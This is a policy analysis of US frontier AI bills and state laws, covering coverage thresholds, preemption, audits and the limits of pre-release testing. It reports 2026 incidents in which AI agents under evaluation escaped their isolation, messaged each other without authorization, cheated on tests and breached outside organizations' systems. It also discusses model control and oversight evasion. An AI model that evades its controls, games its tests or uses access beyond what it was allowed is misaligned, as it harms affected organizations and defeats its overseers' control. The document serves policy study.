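A capability threshold is closest to what lawmakers worry about, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training, so the threshold cannot determine which companies must take precautions during the first training run. Test results also depend on how hard the developer tries to draw out the model's capabilities, so a developer that makes little effort may get a misleadingly low score. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat all developers alike.

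Anthropic (2026) takes a mixed approach in its June framework, which sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that threshold, the rules would apply only to developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The framework suggests adding a capability threshold later, because dangerous models may eventually need less compute. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill in Congress, which a company spokesperson said represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft, and the draft's coverage test may differ from the published framework's.

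### How the tests compare

The states have converged on using compute and revenue to decide which developers to cover. California's SB 53 applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

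New York's RAISE Act originally required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. The final version follows California on which models it covers (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*) and uses the same revenue test for large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new state office will have power to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June federal draft largely matched the definitions in recent state measures, including Illinois's SB 315, which was then awaiting signature. The FRONTIER Act would affect SB 315 and other state statutes, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

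| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | Technical test | Money test | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | In House committee | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | Commerce Department, upward only |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | In House committee | Same | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Commerce Department, upward only |
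| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | In House committee | Same | More than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Commerce Department, upward only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | Development computing worth more than $100 million | At least $500 million from the technology in the previous year | Homeland Security, yearly, in either direction |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed September 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary |
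| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal; draft bill private | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | An agency would review it yearly |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Classified cyber threshold | None | Federal agencies; the NSA director designates models |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million annual revenue, for added duties | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
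| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Legislature; a new office makes rules |

The differences matter most for companies just below the largest ones. For example, a company might earn $300 million a year, spend $700 million a year on AI and have trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. After three years, it would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, subject to yearly audits. In California and New York, it would have only the basic duties. The Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's framework would not cover it.

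### Falling training costs

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, with a range of 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. At the central rate, Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ would keep covering a given ability for about 27 months longer than a threshold of 10²⁶.

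A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that small developers gain less than this average implies. Most of the improvement they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage grows with the amount of computing used. For small models, progress had been much slower than earlier estimates suggested. A fixed compute line may therefore remain effective longer for small developers than for large ones. Both studies measured mainly how well models predict text, so neither shows when a model below 10²⁶ could help someone build a weapon.

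### Distilled models and computing at the time of use

Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which takes far less computing power than developing the same skills from scratch. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model directly with reinforcement learning. Pretraining that starting model took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and distillation added very little to that total.

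The FRONTIER Act's rule for counting compute does not mention distillation, so it apparently leaves out the compute used for the larger model whose outputs train the smaller one. A company could then release a distilled model with most of its flagship's abilities without having to publish a transparency report for it. New York's original act had a clause for distilled models with compute costs above $5 million (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*), but the state dropped it when it switched to California's definition. Restoring such a clause would be a simple fix where a developer distills its own model. But if a rival collects a model's answers without permission, the regulator would first have to prove where the training data came from.

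Thresholds based on training compute also miss gains from computing used when a model is run. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on its abstract reasoning test at the standard setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The extra computing went into longer and more numerous attempts at each problem, with no additional training. A capability test would detect this gain if the testers used as much computing as a determined attacker could.

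### Foreign open-weight models

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, measured by an index of many benchmarks. That estimate is more than a year old, and the lag in practical work may be longer, since developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks. Still, with a gap of months, a rule for closed US models could delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably not prevent it.

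Several leading open models came from China and were trained with surprisingly little compute. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The figure for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, is about 3.0 × 10²⁴. Both figures are roughly a thirtieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and below Anthropic's lower threshold. Their successors may be larger, but none of the compute thresholds in the table would have covered these two models even if their developers had been American.

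Rules for foreign models above the threshold are hard to enforce. The FRONTIER Act extends to developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", but a fine would have little effect on a company with no US assets, and the published weights would stay online. A US company that only hosts such a model is not a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. But a startup that modified the model using little compute might qualify as one, because the bill also counts the original training run. The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by covering whoever operates the system. A US cloud provider that earned $500 million from a Chinese model would have to be able to shut it down.

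Industry can fairly object that rules with these gaps burden US companies but not their foreign competitors. The objection is weaker for dangers that appear first at the frontier, such as a new model escaping control during internal use, because such dangers arise inside a few very large companies that most of these thresholds cover well.

### Should officials be able to lower the thresholds?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. It could raise them by regulation but not lower them, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

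The limit gives small companies and their investors some certainty, because an agency could not extend its own authority to cover them. One of the bill's sponsors emphasizes this protection for startups in *Franklin Celebrates Introduction Of Frontier Act To Advance American AI Leadership*, from the Office of Rep. Scott Franklin. California's legislature had the same worry about agencies expanding their authority when it removed the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation. There is also a technical case for raising the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary business software.

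The opposing argument is that the bill's own criteria can call for lower thresholds. The department must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If officials found that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could help build a biological weapon, they could publish the finding but would have to ask Congress to change the law. They also seem to have no way to reverse an increase that turned out to be a mistake.

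Which argument is stronger depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to single out the most capable models of the day, whose dangers nobody has yet studied, has to rise as the frontier advances. One meant to cover every model that can cause a particular known harm has to fall as training gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act's criteria describe the second purpose, but its power only to raise the threshold suits the first.

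Other measures provide for updates that could widen or narrow their coverage. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, as Biometric Update reported. California's technology department must make its first recommendations on the state's definitions by January 1, 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis. The European Union's AI Act, which presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, lets the European Commission amend that figure as algorithms and hardware improve.

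The concern for startups applies mainly to the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, which has no spending requirement. In the upper tiers, the $1 billion spending requirement protects them. Congress could therefore let officials lower the compute threshold only for developers that meet that requirement. This would cover cheaper and distilled models from the largest companies without adding any startups. It would still not cover a dangerous model from a small developer, which only a capability test could do.

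## What must developers do while they build a model?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its AI models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. No customers were using the models in these tests, so rules about release would not have prevented the break-ins. Federal law sets no safety duties for developers while they build and test models, and state laws have only begun to do so.

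### The breaches of 2026

During cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, where they obtained limited private data and login credentials. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

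The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their test. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Few agents gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get an answer.

The behavior had started two months earlier. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left an unauthorized message for others, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet without permission. One team noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the main model's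 training runs and the training had reinforced it.

Anthropic began checking its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By July 24, the review had found three incidents affecting three organizations. In the most serious, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another affected 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

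Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, which left the models connected to the internet even though they had been told they were not. Its newest model stopped once it identified its target as real, while an older one continued, though Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from three cases. The earliest incident was in April, and the company found it within two days of starting to look, so a routine review of test records could have caught it months sooner.

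A rule that applies only at release would not have covered any of this. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would never have required a transparency report for the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had no plan to deploy it. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards its public models usually have, so even a good report on a released version would have revealed little about the version it tested.

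### What would Section 4 require?

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act contains most of the bill's duties before release. The first is a frontier AI framework, which must cover all of a large developer's frontier models. According to the House text, the framework must include the company's risk thresholds, how it tests whether a model exceeds them, and how the results affect its decisions to deploy a model or use it internally. It must also cover how the company uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to serious incidents and makes sure its staff follow the framework.

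Each developer chooses its own thresholds. One company might act when a model gives a novice some useful help with a pathogen, and another only when the model could guide the novice through the whole process. Both companies' frameworks could contain everything the bill lists. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements and would review them yearly, so the strength of the frameworks depends largely on rules that do not exist yet.

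A company could also weaken its framework without anyone's approval. It would have 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. This would let companies respond quickly to new risks, but a company close to breaking a promise could change the promise before explaining why.

The June draft of the bill included a requirement relevant to the Hugging Face case: frameworks had to cover the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use, as Roll Call reported. The July version drops this requirement, although its definition of catastrophic risk still includes a model evading its developer's control. The Under Secretary could restore the requirement by regulation.

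Large developers would also have to register to lawfully develop or operate a frontier model. They would have to file a statement of their owners, offices and contacts, keep it current, and pay a fee. This requirement resembles a license, except that the bill gives officials no power to reject a registration because a model is dangerous.

The maximum penalty for most violations of Section 4 is $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that only just qualifies as very large spends about $9 million a day on AI, so a continuing violation could raise that cost by around 11%. A company that only just qualifies as large spends about $900,000 a day, less than the maximum fine. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, or about 1% of the smaller company's daily spending.

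The ban on false statements covers only the transparency report that accompanies a deployment. Other federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to an agency, so this gap matters mainly for what a company tells the public about its framework. California's SB 53 closes the gap by banning materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer complies with its framework.

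### The yearly audit

Each year a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to records, systems, staff and unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and restrict note-taking.

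The auditor's report would have to explain any material departure from the framework and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It could black out trade secrets and security details but would have to justify each redaction.

This audit checks whether a company keeps the promises in its own framework, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass. Only very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. For the others, the Under Secretary's minimum requirements are the main protection against empty promises.

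The bill also has some drafting problems. It sets the same deadline, a year after enactment, for publishing the framework and hiring the first auditor, so the auditor might have almost nothing to check. One clause gives the Commerce Department a redacted audit report on request, while another requires developers to send the department unredacted copies of whatever they redact. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a group that works on AI auditing, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that it supports the bill but wants some auditing provisions clarified.

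### Protecting the weights

The bill requires developers to describe how they secure model weights but sets no minimum level of security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sets standards for five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the best-equipped governments. A company at the second level could satisfy the bill's text by accurately describing its protections.

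A fixed federal security level would give more protection, but the highest levels are expensive and can slow research because staff have to work on isolated machines. Those levels are easiest to justify for models that could do serious damage if stolen, so the required level should rise with a model's capabilities. The July breach is another reason for strict controls. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, so developers now have to plan for possible intrusions by their own models too.

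### Does "internal use" include training?

Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models at least every three months, unless they and the department agree on another schedule. California already requires similar summaries, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The bill does not define internal use. The term clearly covers employees asking a model to write code, but when an agent acts on real computers during training or testing, a company could argue that it is still developing the model, not using it. OpenAI's problem began in training and caused its damage in testing, so under that narrow reading OpenAI could have left it out of the quarterly summary. Congress could fix this with one sentence defining internal use to include any training or testing in which a model can run code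 or reach a network.

Even on the broad reading, the report might not have helped. A summary at the end of June would have come a month after the first unauthorized internet access and shortly before the breach. But its writers could have included only what they knew, and the news had not reached the right people. The writers might also have decided that an agent leaving messages for other agents fell far short of a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Quarterly reports are better suited to slow changes, such as a company handing more of its research to AI, than to a problem that grows over a few weeks.

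### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often learn of a danger before regulators or auditors do. A safety researcher who sees their employer ignore its own framework may hesitate to report it, because the employer can fire them or enforce a confidentiality agreement.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These employees can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Employees in other jobs have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates.

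The FRONTIER Act has no such section. Obernolte's separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460), has been with the House Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025. The committee had not voted on it as of late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Protection from retaliation might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI silenced the team that saw the early signs, but the information was not passed on. California's rule that directors and officers must receive regular summaries of internal reports comes closer to addressing that problem, provided staff recognize that what they have seen is worth reporting.

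### What do state laws already require?

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage the risk that a model escapes oversight during internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach from January 1, 2027, with oversight by an office in the state's financial regulator.

| | FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
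|---|---|---|---|
| Start of framework duty | At least one year after enactment | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, for large developers | No | No |
| Own whistleblower section | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation, counted daily | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The federal penalty is much larger than California's because it is counted by the day. If a company went 100 days without publishing its framework, the maximum federal penalty would be $100 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation.

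Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits of compliance from 2028, which would make it the first of the three state laws to do so. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in mid-2027, the first federal audits would begin at about the same time as those in Illinois.

California added two laws on AI auditing in 2026. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that assess AI models, and AB 1405 began as a proposal to require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency. The laws do more to support audits than to add duties during training.

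SB 53 had been in force for over four months when OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages. The law required a framework and regular risk summaries, but the breach still happened. This suggests that publishing a plan for internal risk achieves little unless someone also checks that the isolation works and the monitoring catches what it should. One failure cannot show that the duties are useless, since they may have prevented others.

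### Do developers keep their own promises?

The available studies measure the quality of developers' promises, or how much companies disclose, better than they measure compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public information to score 16 companies. The average company earned little more than half the available points. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they sensibly kept private, so the low score is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor protection.

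*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so a company could follow a framework like these perfectly and still manage its risks badly. The criteria assume that practices from older industries suit AI, which is debatable, but it seems hard to object to requiring a company to state clearly what would make it stop.

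Vague wording also makes compliance hard to judge. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. An auditor would have better access to the facts but would still have to interpret the same wording.

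### How the companies' promises changed in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

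A promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and the new version removes the promise exactly then. The change has a reasonable argument behind it, which is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the frontier still advances and less careful firms may end up leading it. A legal duty on every large developer would weaken that argument, at least among US companies. SB 53 cannot do this by itself, because it requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company rewrite it.

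In September 2026 OpenAI proposed moving the main safety decision earlier, by having developers prepare a safety case before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people.

The argument is harder to make for a model that does not exist yet. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it even if it tried, or it can be trusted not to try. Before training, nobody can test the model's abilities or trustworthiness, so the developer has to rely on forecasts from smaller models and, above all, on the argument that controls would stop it.

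Suppose OpenAI had written such a safety case in the spring for the runs that led to the July breach. It would have rested on the claim that the agents could not reach the internet or one another, supported by tests of their isolation. The events of May 12 and May 26 would have disproved that claim, and the company would have had to stop the run or find another argument. A good safety case is therefore useful during training as well as before it, because staff know in advance which observations should make them stop.

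A bad safety case can create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, even though it had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. AI developers would face similar pressure with an expensive training run waiting to start. An outside reviewer with the power to reject the safety case would help, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced requires neither the review nor the safety case.

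### What would happen to the state laws?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act limits its ban on "new substantive obligations" from states to transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate those who use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. The June draft's clause was broader and covered state laws on the development of AI models in general. It could have displaced all three state frontier laws and several others, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

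The word "new" could mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, which would not affect SB 53, or any obligation that the federal act does not contain. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the section is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which supports the second reading. A court might still prefer the bill's text to a summary, so Congress should define the term.

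On that second reading, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules on the day the bill became law, because preemption has no delayed start. The federal framework duty would not begin until at least a year later. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asks Congress to leave state laws in place until the federal ones are ready. This would add little to the industry's burden, because its largest companies already comply with SB 53.

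The part on incident reporting is also broader than the bill's own duties, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" with no minimum model size. A state might be unable to require incident reports from the developer of a small medical model, even though the federal bill would not require them. Whistleblower protection probably survives, since Section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

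Trahan's November 19 outline would preserve more protective state laws, but it needs a way to identify them, because state and federal laws differ on several points. California's law, for example, is weaker on audits but stronger on false statements. A court that compared whole statutes would have to weigh the audit rules against the rules on false statements, while comparing each duty separately would leave developers with a mixture of state and federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) also raises the question of who would decide, which the full text of the revision will need to specify.

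### One national rule or a federal minimum?

The sponsors originally argued that uniform standards would spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The dangers also cross state lines, and the federal government has classified information and technical staff that no state can match. A company trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set national policy even though voters elsewhere have no say.

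The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast notes. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. States enacted 131 of those in 2025, on many subjects, so the estimate is little guide to the cost of three similar laws for a handful of frontier developers.

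Supporters of a federal minimum reply that the states acted while Congress did not. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that, in lawyers' view, the draft's frontier provisions appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress had preempted state laws in 2025, it would have had less to draw on. A federal ceiling would also lock in the rules when nobody knows which of them work, and Congress may take years to correct a mistake.

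In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it preempted so much state law. He then praised the narrower July bill. Bullock, at least, objected more to the extent of the draft's preemption than to preemption itself.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Executive Order 14365, signed that December, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' federal broadband money at risk. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some of these laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group,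 says that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws. An agency's opinion does not bind a court, so the administration would need to win case by case.

Federal pressure can stop a state bill even where the legal argument against it is weak. A Republican bill in Utah would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A federal minimum would protect a law like Utah's from preemption, but it wouldn't stop the White House from lobbying against one.

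Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that displacing state laws will take a deal between the parties. One possible deal would treat duties differently depending on how burdensome duplication is. Companies would benefit from submitting frameworks and risk summaries in one format to one recipient, and the public would lose little if the federal version were at least as strict. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. States could keep regulating duties that Congress leaves out, such as whistleblower protection, and developers that the federal act does not cover. Each remaining federal duty would preempt its state counterpart on the day it took effect.

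## What can tests before release show?

A frontier AI framework commits a developer to act when tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, so the commitment is only as reliable as the tests. Good tests exist for some dangers, particularly hacking, but even these are much less conclusive than their scores suggest.

### From a feared harm to a decision

A risk assessment begins with a specific harm and a route to it, because a claim like "the model could help terrorists" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that a person with no laboratory training could use the model's advice to produce a dangerous virus. That person would have to obtain materials, assemble DNA, keep cells alive, produce the virus in them and spread it. At each step, the model's help might allow the person to succeed, or the person might fail even with it.

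Testers then choose tasks to stand in for those steps, since nobody can carry out a real attack as a test. The cheapest tasks are written questions about laboratory methods, which don't show whether the person reading the answers can keep cells alive. The most expensive put people in a laboratory with a harmless virus. Because the laboratory supplies the materials, these tests don't show whether an attacker could have bought them.

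Testers next try to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, which is called elicitation. METR, a nonprofit tester, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps, and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. They then run the real test on a separate, larger set of tasks, so that they cannot tailor their adjustments to the test itself. The model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all, and people review any attempt that looks like cheating. The work usually takes at least one to two weeks.

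Testers also attack the safeguards, using disguised requests, long conversations and other jailbreaks to see what gets through. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. Others are separate from it, such as classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

Lastly, the developer compares the results with its threshold and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, limit access or wait. It should set the threshold before testing, because a company that has already seen the results can easily convince itself that a slightly higher threshold is safe. Even when the results are clear, someone still has to judge how much risk the model's benefits justify.

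### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Tests before release can show what a model can do, what it tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave, and whether its safeguards hold against someone determined to defeat them.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, which shows the difference between the first question and the last. Claude Fable is for general use, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Fable's classifiers detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. The gap between Fable and Mythos therefore comes entirely from the safeguards, and it would disappear if a thief stole the weights.

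A model's tendencies matter most when it acts as an agent. OpenAI wanted its models to have hacking skills for the July evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, and the damage came from their tendency to use those skills outside the test.

A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing report released with the model on September 22, describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards, including classifiers, that customers' requests pass through. The model helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Protection against misuse therefore depends more on the classifiers. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity and temporarily set the classifiers to block more than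 usual, so they also reject some harmless requests.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Some of the clearest public results on hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

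A real intrusion takes many such steps in a row, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16.

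AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model could also attack well-defended networks, because the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alerts had no consequences for the model. A bank's security team might stop the same attack early.

In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed Cooling Tower, but this was poor evidence about industrial systems because the model got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to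 get through first.

The change from April to May came without a new model name. If a developer tests one version and releases a later one, the results may understate what the released model can do. The FRONTIER Act's duty to reassess after a "substantial modification" would help only if the definition covers improvements like this one.

These figures became part of an argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, though ten attempts per model are too few to settle it. The company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

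### How much can ten runs show?

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all ten attempts. Its true success rate could still be well above zero, just as a die can go ten rolls without a six. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

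p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a task ten times in a row, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 26%. A model with a 26% success rate would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 20. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 attempts, all of them failures. After many attempts without a success, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts.

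When some attempts succeed, the calculation gives both the lowest and the highest success rate that fit the result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the range is about 7% to 65%. The table also shows the chance that an attacker with the same model would succeed at least once in ten further attempts.

| Test result | True success rates that fit it, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts |
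|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Below 26% | Up to 95% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 50% to nearly 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 95% to nearly 100% |
| 0 of 100 | Below 3% | Up to 26% |
| 0 of 300 | Below 1% | Up to 10% |

The ranges for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap widely. If two equally good models made 10 attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, a given model would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. So the attack results alone do not show that the newer Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5, or even than its own earlier version. Its success on Cooling Tower is additional evidence that it improved. The average number of steps completed is also more informative than the number of finished attacks, because it distinguishes a run that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 3.

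Attackers can often retry, so a low success rate offers less protection than it seems to. How much less depends on what happens when an attack fails. Someone probing a neglected server loses little by failing, but a failed attack on a watched network may alert the defenders and prevent a retry.

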